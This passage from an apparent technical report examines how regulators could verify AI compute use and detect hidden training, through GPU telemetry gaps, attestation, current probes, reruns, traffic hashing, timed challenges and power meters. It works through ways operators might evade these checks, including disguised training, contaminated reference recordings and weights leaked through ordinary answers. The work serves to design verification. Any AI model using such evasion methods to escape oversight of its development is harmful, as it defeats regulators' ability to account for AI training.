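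| 1,000,000 GPUs, one year | 1.3 × 10^26 | 0.08% | 0.8% |

A regulator should therefore set a limit on unaccounted-for GPU-hours and use it to calculate the permitted percentage for each operator, instead of accepting 99% coverage from everyone. Unaccounted-for hours should also carry over between reporting periods, because a developer can save a partly trained model and resume training in a later gap.

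The calculation assumes that the evidence for the other 99% is sound. If the operator can substitute traces, it can train during hours that seem fully covered, and the limit no longer holds. The calculation also leaves out disguised workloads that the classifier misses and GPUs that aren't in the registry. Baker and colleagues point out that small violations in different categories could add up to a large one. They propose a safety margin, such as applying half the overall threshold to each category.

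An energy counter can lower the estimate of how much computing a GPU did during a gap in the measurements. If the counter barely rose, the GPU was probably idle, and the verifier need not assume that it was calculating at full speed. A large rise is harder to convert into operations, because the energy per operation varies so much with the work and the chip's settings.

The pattern of a gap matters as well as its size. In the 10,000-GPU example, the same total gap could mean that each GPU sends no measurements for about 14 minutes a day at unrelated times, that all 10,000 send none for the same 21.6 hours, or that the same 100 send none for the full 90 days. A large training run needs many GPUs to exchange results, so scattered gaps are of little use to it. A gap that many GPUs share, or one that lasts for months on the same group, could contain an uninterrupted run.

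If the GPUs failed independently, about 100 would be silent at any moment, and the number would rarely exceed 130. A verifier could investigate whenever the count rose well above 130. But genuine failures also come in clusters, since one broken network switch can cut off a whole rack. The verifier could therefore check the silent GPUs against a map of the network. A shared switch would suggest a fault, while a shared job with no shared switch would suggest tampering. Training methods that let groups of GPUs work for longer between exchanging data would make smaller and less regular gaps useful for hiding training too.

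### How emissions rules treat missing readings

US air pollution law already has detailed rules for gaps in records that the monitored party keeps. Power plants measure the sulphur dioxide in their exhaust gases with continuous monitors, which sometimes fail. eCFR's *§ 75.33 Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*, in the online US Code of Federal Regulations, specifies what the plant must enter for each missing hour. The value depends on the length of the gap and on the monitor's past availability, which eCFR's *§ 75.32 Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures* requires the plant to calculate from the time the monitor passes its first certification.

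| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Sulphur dioxide value for each missing hour |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average, or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to under 95% | Over 8 hours | That average, or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours if higher |
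| 80% to under 90% | Any | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| Under 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially produce |

A plant with a reliable monitor loses little from a short failure, but one whose monitor keeps failing has to report more and more pollution, up to the most it could produce. The regulator never has to prove why the monitor failed. The rule lets a plant report a lower value if it has equipment that removes sulphur dioxide and can show that the equipment worked properly during the gap.

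A verifier of AI compute could use much of this, but not the averages in the mildest cases, because they assume that the hours around a gap resemble the hours inside it. An operator hiding training could run inference before and after the gap, and the missing hours would then be counted as inference. It would be safer to start with the bottom row of the table and count every unexplained GPU-hour at the GPU's maximum speed. Readings from a reliable energy counter could then justify a lower count for a GPU that had been idle, just as proof of working pollution controls does for a plant.

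A verifier that adds operations to an operator's total because evidence is missing should record them separately from the measurements. If it adds 3.1 × 10^23 operations, for example, the record should still show the hours with missing evidence as unknown. Otherwise a later reader might mistake the estimate for a measurement, or conclude that the operator had admitted to the work.

### Outages and refusals

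Baker and colleagues' stricter rule makes a refusal to cooperate a violation in itself. The verifier could go further and presume a substantive violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, by treating the operator as having trained during the gap. A strong argument for this presumption is that an operator who intends to train will prefer to leave a gap if the penalty for a gap is smaller than the penalty for forbidden training.

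The argument against treating every gap in the measurements as a violation is that equipment breaks. If each of 10,000 GPUs lost its connection once a year, there would be about 27 interruptions a day. A treaty body that called each one a violation would soon have made thousands of accusations that nobody believed, and it could easily miss a real violation among them.

Local buffering removes much of this conflict. The GPU, or a storage device beside it, would keep the signed entries during a network failure and send them afterwards. Nine readings a second at four bytes each come to about 3 megabytes a day, so an operator could not plausibly claim to have run out of space. The chain would place late entries between the last entry with a beacon value from before the failure and the first with a value from after it. The GPU must have signed them in that order, so the operator could not fill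 the gap with entries from the previous month. Their exact times within the outage would depend on the GPU's own clock.

A workable rule might give the operator an hour to report an outage and a week to deliver the stored entries. After that, the missing hours would count as unaccounted GPU-hours, as if the GPU had run at the highest plausible speed. The verifier would then presume a violation in far fewer cases. For example, a GPU's protected count might show that it wrote 168 hourly entries in a week, while the operator delivers 120 and refuses to hand over the rest, which a network fault can't explain. If a GPU burned out and its log was destroyed, the case would be more ambiguous, and the verifier could inspect the remains before deciding.

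Baker and colleagues describe increasingly severe responses to ambiguous cases. The verifier could first ask for clarification, then investigate the site or group of chips, and then demand more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows. They compare a focused investigation to the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of taking a new inventory of a nuclear facility after some unclear findings. Such an inventory is slow, and its expense gives operators a reason to keep good records. In more serious cases, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. Partial penalties would deter an operator from accumulating a large violation through many small gaps, each with a plausible excuse.

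Koopmanschap and Barten also favour switching off hardware where verification can't provide assurance, and checking continuously that it stays off. As a last resort, they would shut down the entire facility. They consider this reliable because, in the system they envision, every chip is in a monitored building where the operator can cut the power from a single point. But a GPU without power can't sign a report that it is off, so the check has to come from inspectors, seals or a meter on the power supply.

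Shutting down a whole data centre over a gap in its records would waste a lot of money if the gap had an innocent cause. At $2 for an H100-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, pausing 10,000 GPUs would cost about $480,000 a day. If a month of records were missing for only 100 of them, pausing only those would cost $4,800 a day. The verifier could justify the smaller pause on much weaker suspicion, provided that it trusted the reports from the other 9,900.

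## Tying a measurement to the declared workload

Even a true, fresh trace from the right GPU can have a false label. For example, GPU A might draw 640 watts for nine hours while training an undeclared model, and the operator could relabel the job as work on an approved one.

The readings can't show that the label is false, because many different programs produce the same readings. A few high-energy operations can draw exactly as much power as many low-energy ones. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used per operation on an A100 varied by a factor of about 25, mainly because of the number format. Two models of the same size, trained with the same code on different data, would probably be even harder to tell apart.

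### Three claims about a workload

A verifier might want to establish any of the following, each of which needs more evidence than the one before.

1. The GPU was training, or it was not. Classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's can support this claim if the telemetry is honest. It would be enough for a rule that banned all training on a cluster, but not for one that allowed some models and prohibited others.

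2. The GPU ran the declared program, meaning particular code with a particular model and data. A regulator needs to know this to add a run's operations to the right model's total under a law such as SB 53.

3. The GPU ran only the declared program. An operator could run the declared job honestly and use the GPU's spare capacity for something else.

Proof that a declared job ran does not rule out a hidden one beside it. In Kimpson and colleagues' worst case for a power meter, the declared job uses 42% of an A100's capacity for 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is free for the other 58% of the time and can perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so a hidden job could perform 1.16 times as many operations as the chip's full 16-bit capacity. If the declared job were smaller, a hidden job that filled the remaining time would use more energy than the operator could explain. If the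 declared job were larger, it would leave less time for a hidden one, and if it fully occupied the chip, it would leave none.

This calculation assumes that the declared job really ran. Kimpson and colleagues say a power meter cannot confirm this. A verifier therefore needs another way to identify the program.

### Identifying the program through attestation

A GPU's attestation report doesn't identify the program the GPU is running, so the verifier has to learn this from the software that loads the program. In a confidential VM, the CPU can attest that software. If the software is an approved version that hashes each program before running it, the verifier can compare the hash with the declaration.

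*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for language models, using Intel's confidential VMs and an H100. For a training job, software in the VM hashes the training data, the settings, the model's architecture, its tokenizer and the finished model. It combines these hashes with the name of the operation and a challenge, which can serve as a nonce, and the CPU signs the result. The signed report links the finished model to the data and settings that produced it. The evidence also includes the GPU's attestation.

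Similar reports cover fine-tuning, evaluation and inference, and a verifier can link them. If the final model hash in a fine-tuning report matches the model hash in an inference report, the answers came from that fine-tuned model.

Training data is often too large for the VM's protected memory, and training programs usually read it in random order from an ordinary disk, where a dishonest host could change it after the software had hashed it. The system therefore hashes each record together with its position when it reads the record, and combines the hashes into a value that does not depend on the reading order. The value would change if the host replaced or rearranged records.

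The table shows how much time the measurements and attestation added in some of the tests. The data came from disk in the first three.

| Operation | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, with 124 million parameters | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1.4% |
| Preparing a small dataset | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |
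| A chat session of 50 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| One prompt to Llama 3.1 8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 198% |

Hashing took about 27 seconds for the single prompt and 28 for the 50-prompt session, so a verifier could reduce the time added per prompt by attesting long sessions. When the training data fitted into protected memory, the extra time for training fell to about 0.01%. All these figures are in addition to the overhead of confidential computing itself, because the tests without attestation also ran in a confidential VM.

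The system gives good evidence that a declared program ran, provided the host cannot tamper with the hardware. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks and the physical swapping of GPUs, but an operator with access to the building could do both. They also leave distributed training to future work, although training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs.

Each report covers one requested operation, so an operator could request reports for its declared jobs and none for a hidden job that ran between them. The signed fields also omit power readings and start and end times. To tie GPU A's nine-hour trace to a job, a verifier would need the approved software to add to the report both a hash of the trace and time-beacon values from the job's start and end.

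### Workload certificates

The workload certificates that Baker and colleagues propose would leave the operator less choice about what to report. Secure boot would ensure that every chip ran approved system software, which would create a certificate for every job.

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it is training or inference. It also states which memory locations or data packets will hold the model's weights, the training data and users' data. The code counts as declared because the operator has loaded it.

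2. The system software compares the declaration with the code and with what happens as the job runs. It can't simply assume that the cluster's output is the trained model, because the operator could encode a different model in harmless-looking output. But it can look for the usual structure of training, in which GPUs repeatedly combine their updates to the weights.

3. The software checks that the model, data and code comply with the rules, for example by confirming the result of a required safety test.

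4. The verifier uses the count of certificates and their GPU-hours to check that none are missing.

The checks in steps 2 and 3 could run on the cluster or in a confidential computing environment. Alternatively, the software could sign a log for the verifier to test later.

Certificates of this kind could show that a GPU ran only its declared jobs, because the system software would be present the whole time. This works only if every chip in the cluster has that software. A chip without it could exchange data with the others and leave no record, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip require its partners to prove they also run the approved software.

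Nobody yet knows how to carry out step 2 reliably. Baker and colleagues describe it as an open problem for system software to confirm the code and the location of the model and data when the operator has tried to obscure them. An honest company's code also changes constantly, so the checks would have to tolerate new training methods without accepting disguised ones.

### Comparing a GPU with recordings of its declared work

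Kimpson tested a declaration without looking at the program, using a monitor that flags any departure from the declared work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, and the one that Gargiulo and Kulp applied to readings from a current probe, instead learn to recognize training. Scher and Thiergart had suggested Kimpson's approach, and Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried it with measurements from outside the chip.

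The monitor needs two sets of reference recordings. It learns the patterns of the declared work from the first set. In the experiment, that work was generating tokens, reading prompts and idling. It uses the second set, recorded on a different day, to set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of the five-second windows in that set exceed it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current in total, and all the AI work used one small model with 168 million parameters.

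In one test, training ran as a separate program beside declared inference and used the capacity that inference left spare. Kimpson aimed to give training a quarter, half or three-quarters of the GPU's time, and the monitor flagged every window in all three cases. It also flagged 0.6% of windows in which the GPU was only generating tokens as declared, and 0.1% of windows in which it was idle.

The margin between hidden and declared work was small. The least suspicious window of hidden training scored 0.658, against an alarm threshold of 0.629. Kimpson estimated that a different sample of reference recordings could have raised the threshold to 0.641.

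The false alarm rate of one in 8.8 hours is also uncertain, because the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The monitor watched declared inference for only 28.5 minutes of the test day. It raised no alarm in that time, but Kimpson calculated that the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour. At that rate, a verifier watching 10,000 busy GPUs would receive about 1.5 million false alarms a day.

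### When the reference recordings are wrong

Contaminating the threshold recordings with only 90 seconds of training, against 28 minutes of declared work, blinded Kimpson's monitor. When training instead made up 7% of the first set of recordings, the monitor no longer detected ordinary full fine-tuning but still caught all the LoRA fine-tuning.

An honest omission can be just as harmful. Kimpson left both idling and prompt reading out of the first set but kept idling in the second. The monitor had not been trained on idling, so it gave idle windows high scores, which pushed the threshold up. It then missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no alarm on declared work. The near-constant alarms on an idle GPU, which would have alerted a verifier to the mistake, appeared only when idling was missing from both sets.

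Keeping training out of the recordings is close to the original problem, because the operator controls what its GPU runs. Kimpson compares it to verifying nuclear warheads against a template, where the hard part is showing that the template is authentic. Inspectors could restart the server from their own software, but they would then rely on the server's firmware.

The recordings should also cover several days. When the references came from about four minutes of one day's inference, the monitor flagged 11% of the rest of that day's run and 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson recommends testing the finished monitor on known training that resembles the hidden work it is supposed to catch.

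An alarm shows only that the GPU departed from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm for 99.8% of the time the GPU spent on undeclared work unrelated to AI. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded all its updates. An operator with many customers would have to declare and record every kind of work they might run, and Kimpson did not test how that burden would grow.

The lack of an alarm from the monitor doesn't prove that the declared program ran. Every recording came from the same small model, so the study does not show whether supply current would reveal a switch to another model with the same architecture. A verifier who needs to know which model ran has to examine the computation itself.

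### Rerunning a sample of the work

The usual way to check a computation is to repeat part of it. While the job runs, the operator saves its inputs, outputs and some intermediate results, and commits to them by sending the verifier their hashes. The verifier then chooses a random sample, reruns it on a machine it trusts, and compares the results.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues built such a system for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model (*Trusting What You Cannot See*, 2026). The system divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers of the model for a few training steps. The customer picks some blocks, and a protected environment on the provider's CPU reruns them. The customer learns whether the results match but never sees the model's weights.

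Suppose the provider has falsified a fraction *f* of the blocks. If the customer checks *n* blocks at random, the chance of finding at least one false block is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a tenth of the blocks are false, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Small changes are harder to find. In calculations for Llama 3.1 8B, checking 5% of the blocks gave an 87% chance of catching a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. If the provider altered a tenth of the model's parameters at a single step, the customer had to check half of the blocks for a 50% chance of catching it.

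The system added 18–36% to the training time of Llama 3.1 8B and 11–28% to that of Qwen3-14B, depending on block size. For Qwen3-14B, it also had to store at least 179 gigabytes for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes, so a frontier developer would probably have to save results less often and recompute more of them during a check.

Jin and colleagues could assume that the customer had supplied the data and settings, but a regulator cannot, because the operator writes the whole declaration. Baker and colleagues therefore distinguish two properties of a declared job. The job is faithful if rerunning it gives the declared results, and unique if the operator could not in practice have produced the record without running that job. Rerunning a sample tests faithfulness but is not enough to establish uniqueness.

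Verifiers can add constraints that make a false record harder to construct. They could require the model's starting weights and the order of its training data to come from random numbers that the operator did not choose. They could also check that each saved version of the model has memorized its most recent training data, as normally happens during training. A random data order is not possible in some reinforcement learning, where the model generates new training data as it learns. There is also no proof that these constraints rule out every false record.

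The verifier must also inspect the code. If the declared code loaded a stored result instead of calculating one, the rerun would load the same result and match.

Even if a record is unique and accurate, the GPU may also have run undeclared work. Accounting for GPU-hours could expose that work, but an operator might inflate its declarations to cover the time spent on hidden jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest looking for duplicate jobs and for declared calculations that contribute nothing to the result, and expect the useless calculations to be harder to find.

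### When an honest rerun gives different numbers

GPUs round their results after each addition, so the same numbers can give slightly different totals when a GPU adds them in a different order. The order depends on the GPU model, the software and how many requests the GPU processes in one batch. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that such differences can accumulate over a training run and produce different weights. A verifier who demanded an exact match might therefore accuse an honest operator.

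Most schemes allow for small differences, which also lets a dishonest operator make small changes undetected. Jin and colleagues measured how much a model's intermediate results would have to change to alter its output. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, some harmful changes during inference were about as small as ordinary rounding errors, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and a threshold could separate them. Tampering with weights during training was easier to detect because harmful changes were far larger than rounding errors, even with bfloat16.

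With better records, much of inference can be checked without a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, got bit-identical results when the GPU model, software versions, number format, division of the model across GPUs and batch size stayed the same. Only the batch size normally changes while a service is running, so the operator would have to log one more number each time the model ran. The exceptions were some programs for compressed models, which use "atomic" additions whose order is unpredictable.

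The verifier would not need the same kind of GPU. Cankaya wrote an emulator for ordinary CPUs that exactly reproduced the calculations of several NVIDIA GPUs, including a complete pass through a 4-billion-parameter model.

An exact match can also give some evidence that there was no hidden work. If an operator secretly added requests to a batch, the larger batch could change the rounding in the declared requests. But Cankaya found that batch size made no difference to the results when the models were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens, so a match on such prompts would not rule out additional requests.

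Exact comparison suits an operator that uses a few fixed configurations. But real services often combine several types of GPU with their own custom software, and *DiFR* (2025) predicts that verifiers will still need statistical comparisons for such services. A treaty could limit operators to configurations that a verifier can reproduce, but this might slow their services or delay improvements.

### Recording everything that enters and leaves a cluster

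Rerunning declared jobs can't reveal a job the operator didn't declare. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose recording all the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. A device on each connection would hash the data and send only the hashes to the verifier, and the operator would keep the data.

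The verifier could later pick any hash and ask for the original data. The operator would have to produce data that matched the hash, and a separate secure facility would rerun the job that supposedly received or generated it. If 0.1% of the records were false, checking 3,200 at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, however much traffic there was.

Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. Passive optical splitters would give each side a copy of the signals, so the operator could check that only hashes reached the verifier, and the verifier could check that nobody had altered them. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design and cost estimates but have not yet tested a working device.

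The device would make it difficult to get a trained model out of the data centre, but it would not prevent hidden training inside. An operator could still train an undeclared model, use it in the same building, and send out only a short answer. The answer to a yes-or-no question needs just one bit, while a model's weights can take up a terabyte. If the work produced no output at all, the traffic record would contain nothing to challenge.

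An operator could also hide information in a model's ordinary answers to users. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden data if reruns tolerate rounding differences. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact reruns would prevent most of this leakage, which is a strong reason to log the batch sizes they require.

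The design assumes that inspectors can prevent data from leaving by any other route, such as a concealed radio transmitter. It also does not limit hidden instructions coming in, since users' requests can contain almost anything.

A verifier could observe work inside the cluster by tapping the connections between servers. Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would see roughly 100 gigabytes of traffic a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the taps could keep only samples. Nobody has yet shown how to use such samples to confirm that a cluster ran only its declared work. As a simpler check, the verifier could fill most of the cluster's memory with its own data and ask for it back. That would leave little room for a hidden job at that moment, but would also interrupt the declared one.

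### Confidentiality and precision

The methods that identify a job most precisely need the most access to it. Hashes, protected environments and secure facilities can keep much of the information about the job from the verifier's staff.

| Method | What the verifier receives | What the operator must expose to a trusted environment | Most precise claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training classifier | Telemetry | Nothing more | The GPU was training or not |
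| Recordings of declared work | Current readings and a list of workloads | Nothing more, but inspectors must supervise the recordings | The work resembled the declared work |
| Attested jobs | Hashes of the model, data and settings | The whole job | The declared program ran |
| Workload certificates | Certificates and the results of checks | The whole job, continuously | Only declared programs ran |
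| Rerunning samples | Hashes and the results of comparisons | Weights and data for the sampled parts | The declared program ran |
| Hashes of cluster traffic | Hashes and the results of reruns | Users' data and the model, when challenged | Declared jobs account for the recorded traffic |

A hash hides data only from someone who can't guess what the data is. A verifier with a copy of a public dataset could hash it the same way and find out whether a company had trained on it. The company could prevent this by combining the data with a secret random number before hashing. But the verifier then couldn't compare the hash with a public reference unless the company revealed the number or proved the match in a protected environment.

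Rerunning a job requires its actual weights and data, so the parties have to agree on where to do it. A protected environment on the operator's own CPU, as in Jin and colleagues' system, keeps the weights on site, but an operator who extracted the CPU's attestation key could forge the verdict. A facility guarded by both sides would be harder to corrupt, but the operator would have to send its model there, and perhaps its users' conversations. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting the result of each confidential check to a few bits, so that little could leak even if the verifier's program were written to copy the data.

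Supply current reveals much less about a model than a rerun does, so a verifier could monitor the current continuously and ask for reruns after an alarm. The verifier should also rerun some jobs at random, because a monitor with contaminated reference recordings might never raise an alarm.

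## Measurements from instruments the operator does not control

A verifier who can't trust a host's reports can measure the effects of GPU use directly. A busy GPU draws more current through its power cables and has less capacity left for other work. The operator could make the driver report 400 watts while the GPU draws 640, but a probe on the power cable would still measure the real current.

An operator that does not control the measuring instrument is in much the same position as a tenant, who can change the measurements only by changing the computation. But the operator still has physical access to the building, so it could interfere with the instrument or its surroundings. The table shows what a verifier would still have to trust.

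| Instrument | What it measures | What the verifier must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Current probe on a GPU's power cable | Rapid changes in current | The probe is on the right cable, senses only that GPU's current, and sends its readings unaltered |
| Timed challenge | How fast a GPU solves a puzzle | The declared GPU solved the puzzle without outside help |
| Power meter on a server, rack or building | Total power | All the power passes through the meter, and the estimate for other equipment is right |
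| Network tap | Data entering or leaving a cluster | All the data passes through the tap |

### A current probe on one GPU

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a current probe in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026). They clamped a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the power-supply wires of one H200 GPU. In their scenario, the verifier owns the probe and the operator fully controls the GPU.

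The dataset contains 930 five-second recordings of genuine work, taken at 10 million measurements a second. They cover 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, as well as 25 non-AI workloads. Another 680 recordings show the same models' training disguised in four ways.

A two-stage random forest, similar to the one Rahman and Tajdari used on telemetry, distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Unlike inference, training includes an optimizer update, in which the GPU changes the model's weights. Memory speed limits this step, so the current drops briefly, and this drop is the main sign of training.

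A verifier could probably use a much slower instrument. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to 38,000 measurements a second, accuracy was still about 95%. At two bytes per measurement, that rate would produce 6.6 gigabytes of data per GPU each day, compared with 1.7 terabytes at the full rate.

The next table shows how often the classifier detected each disguise. The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 models. The last column shows how much each disguise slowed training on the four models with reported slowdown figures.

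| Disguise | Detection by a classifier that had seen no disguises | Detection by a classifier that had seen the other three | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates split into pieces | 100% | 100% | 28–56% |
| Throttled training | 74–92% | 100% | 39–42% |
| Training diluted with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% | 48–56% |
| LoRA diluted with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% | 34–69% |

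To catch diluted LoRA, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule that looks for a single brief, deep dip in the current, dominated by low frequencies. The rule raised detection to at least 98% for the classifier trained on the other disguises. Because they designed it for this particular disguise, the figure doesn't show how well the detector would handle one that nobody had anticipated. The rule also added some false alarms on recordings that they had not used to set its threshold.

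Disguising a job slows it down, so it needs more GPU-hours. A job that normally takes 1,000 GPU-hours would take about 1,390 with a 28% loss of speed and 3,260 with a 69% loss.

A common engineering practice might hide training with much less overhead. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs pause together to exchange data, and the resulting swings in power can endanger the electricity grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) describes a program Meta uses to fill these pauses with dummy calculations that draw up to 800 watts per GPU. The program removed the training pulses from the cluster's power draw and slowed the work by less than 3%. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test a GPU running such a program, so it is unclear whether their probe would still detect the weight updates. An honest operator would also have a good reason to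 run one, so the verifier could not treat a smooth signal as evidence of cheating.

Gargiulo and Kulp made all their recordings on a single H200. Kimpson also used an H200 to compare current with a declared job, so the two studies cover only one type of GPU. In Gargiulo and Kulp's recordings, the inference workloads processed prompts but did not generate answers, and every workload ran in a continuous loop. A GPU serving real users would switch between processing prompts, generating answers and waiting, which might cause more false alarms.

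The probe senses only changes in current, so it can't measure a GPU's total energy use. A verifier who wanted to check the 5.4 kilowatt-hours on GPU A's energy counter would need a separate meter.

### Timed challenges

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared et al., February 2026) describes a method that needs no extra equipment in the data centre. The verifier sends the GPU a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. If the GPU is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late.

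The researchers consider four trust settings.

| Host | GPU | What a challenge could add |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted | Untrusted | Signs that other work is competing for the GPU, even though attestation fails |
| Has a protected environment | Untrusted | The same signs, with a trustworthy record of questions and answers |
| In confidential computing mode | In confidential computing mode | Information about how heavily the GPU is working, which this mode does not guarantee |
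| Trusted | Untrusted | A rough measure of the GPU's activity, taken by the host |

An operator hiding its own training belongs in the top row. The researchers tried four kinds of challenge that might work there.

In a proof-of-work puzzle, the GPU searches for a number whose hash falls below a target, which it can only find by guessing. If the GPU makes *R* guesses a second and each succeeds with probability *p*, it takes 1/(*Rp*) seconds on average to find an answer. Hidden work that halves the guessing speed therefore doubles the average time. The time for any one puzzle also depends on luck, so the verifier has to average many puzzles. An average over 20 puzzles would typically be off by about 22%, and noticing a 10% slowdown would take several hundred puzzles.

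A verifiable delay function is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Its running time is much more predictable, so the verifier needs fewer rounds. A third kind of puzzle requires the GPU to multiply large matrices, which occupies the same circuits as AI work. The verifier can check the result without repeating the multiplication. Each round of this check misses a wrong result at most half the time, so the five rounds the researchers used would miss one at most about 3% of the time.

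The fourth challenge tests the GPU's memory. The verifier fills much of it with random data, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a hash that depends on that data and a fresh nonce. If the operator has moved the data to the server's main memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection.

Monfared and colleagues tested the challenges on H100 GPUs and on older, smaller T4s. Running a language model alongside a puzzle delayed the answers, and larger models generally caused longer delays. In the memory test on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of challenge data, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the server's main memory. The two sets of times did not overlap, and the researchers could still tell them apart when they sent the challenge over a network.

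The three kinds of calculation puzzle ran continuously, increasing power use, taking up GPU memory and slowing the language model running beside them. The memory test ran at random moments within two-minute periods and had almost no effect on power or speed. But it occupies 60 gigabytes, three-quarters of the memory of a standard 80-gigabyte H100. An honest operator could not run a large model at full speed in the remaining memory, so the test would suit GPUs that an agreement requires to stay idle better than GPUs in normal use.

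A late answer shows that the GPU was busy, but not why. These experiments used inference as the background work, so they don't show whether training would cause a different delay. A punctual answer doesn't show that the GPU was idle, because the operator could have used an idle GPU of the same model to answer while the first one was training. The researchers can recognize a GPU model by its rounding errors but can't distinguish two GPUs of the same model.

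A verifier could challenge every registered GPU at the same moment, which would make it harder for an operator to have free GPUs answer for busy ones. An operator with 10,000 registered GPUs would then need 10,000 free ones, regardless of which GPU answered which challenge. The operator could still use undeclared GPUs in place of busy ones.

Monfared and colleagues describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, rather than full adversarial resistance or proofs". They did not set thresholds or measure how often the tests would miss hidden work or raise false alarms. A late answer could give a verifier reason to examine a GPU more closely, but the verifier would need better evidence to accuse or clear the operator.

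### Checking reported power against a meter

An electricity meter can show whether a data centre is using more power than its declared chips should need. Scher and Thiergart propose this comparison because undeclared chips could be drawing the excess.

The comparison works badly if the verifier takes the expected amount from manufacturers' ratings. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which eight-GPU H100 servers drew at most 8.4 kilowatts during training, although the manufacturer rated them at 10.2. If an operator declared 100 such servers, the verifier would allow for 1,020 kilowatts. The servers would use at most 840, so the operator could run 21 undeclared ones without exceeding the allowance.

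A verifier can also use a meter to check telemetry. The power entering a server must equal the power used by everything inside it, including losses:

metered power = GPUs + processors and memory + everything else

Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, attached a calibrated meter to a server with four H100s. The meter measured 783 watts more than the combined software readings for the GPUs, processors and memory when the server was idle, and 941 watts more when its processors and memory were under heavy load. The paper gives a 5% margin of error for the H100's own power readings under a steady load.

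Suppose GPU A is in a server like this, and all four GPUs report 400 watts.

| Part of the server | Expected power |
|---|---|
| Four GPUs, as reported | 1,600 ± 80 W |
| Processors and memory, as reported | 600 W |
| Everything else | 862 ± 79 W |
| Total | 3,062 ± 159 W |

If GPU A were really drawing 640 watts, the meter would read about 3,302 watts, which is 81 watts above the top of the expected range. But if the other errors lowered the total, the reading could be as low as 3,143 watts and look normal. If all four GPUs were drawing 640 watts, the meter would read about 4,022 watts, which is too high for these errors to explain.

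"Everything else" makes up 28% of the expected total, close to the 27% that *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs* (2026) attributes to fans, storage, network equipment and other supporting parts on another cluster. The operator could also overstate the 600 watts for processors and memory to hide extra GPU power, since those readings come from its software too. A verifier who suspected this could put separate meters on the GPUs.

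When a meter covers additional equipment, that equipment's power use has to be estimated separately. Richart, Paolini and colleagues (2026), in *Green500*, report two measurements of a Swiss university cluster, each using 320 H100s with the same power limit. Meters built into the racks' power strips measured an average of 274 kilowatts. In a later test, separate meters on the building's power rails measured 292 kilowatts, about 6% more. The rails also supplied cooling fans and more network equipment, and the two kinds of meter sampled the power differently. The researchers had also updated the software between the tests, and the cluster ran about 3% faster in the second.

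Meters can also be consistently wrong. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues found that the racks' power supplies reported more power than an oscilloscope or the electrical panel sensors did. A verifier would need to calibrate its meters before treating a small difference as fraud.

A small percentage error can be large in absolute terms. In Meta's planning budget, 36 GPUs account for about 34.6 of a rack's 56 kilowatts. A 5% error in the rack's total is 2.8 kilowatts, about as much as three of the GPUs use. Across the whole cluster of 83,000 GPUs, 5% of the power could supply about 4,150 GPUs and their supporting equipment. Those GPUs would provide 36 million GPU-hours in a year. Ardestani and colleagues estimate that each of these newer GPUs does 2.4 times the work of an H100, so that is equivalent to 87 million H100-hours, enough for a 10^26-operation training run.

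Meters for individual racks or GPUs would reduce the error, and could also show when each GPU was active. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing these active hours with the time the declared work should have taken:

hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilization)

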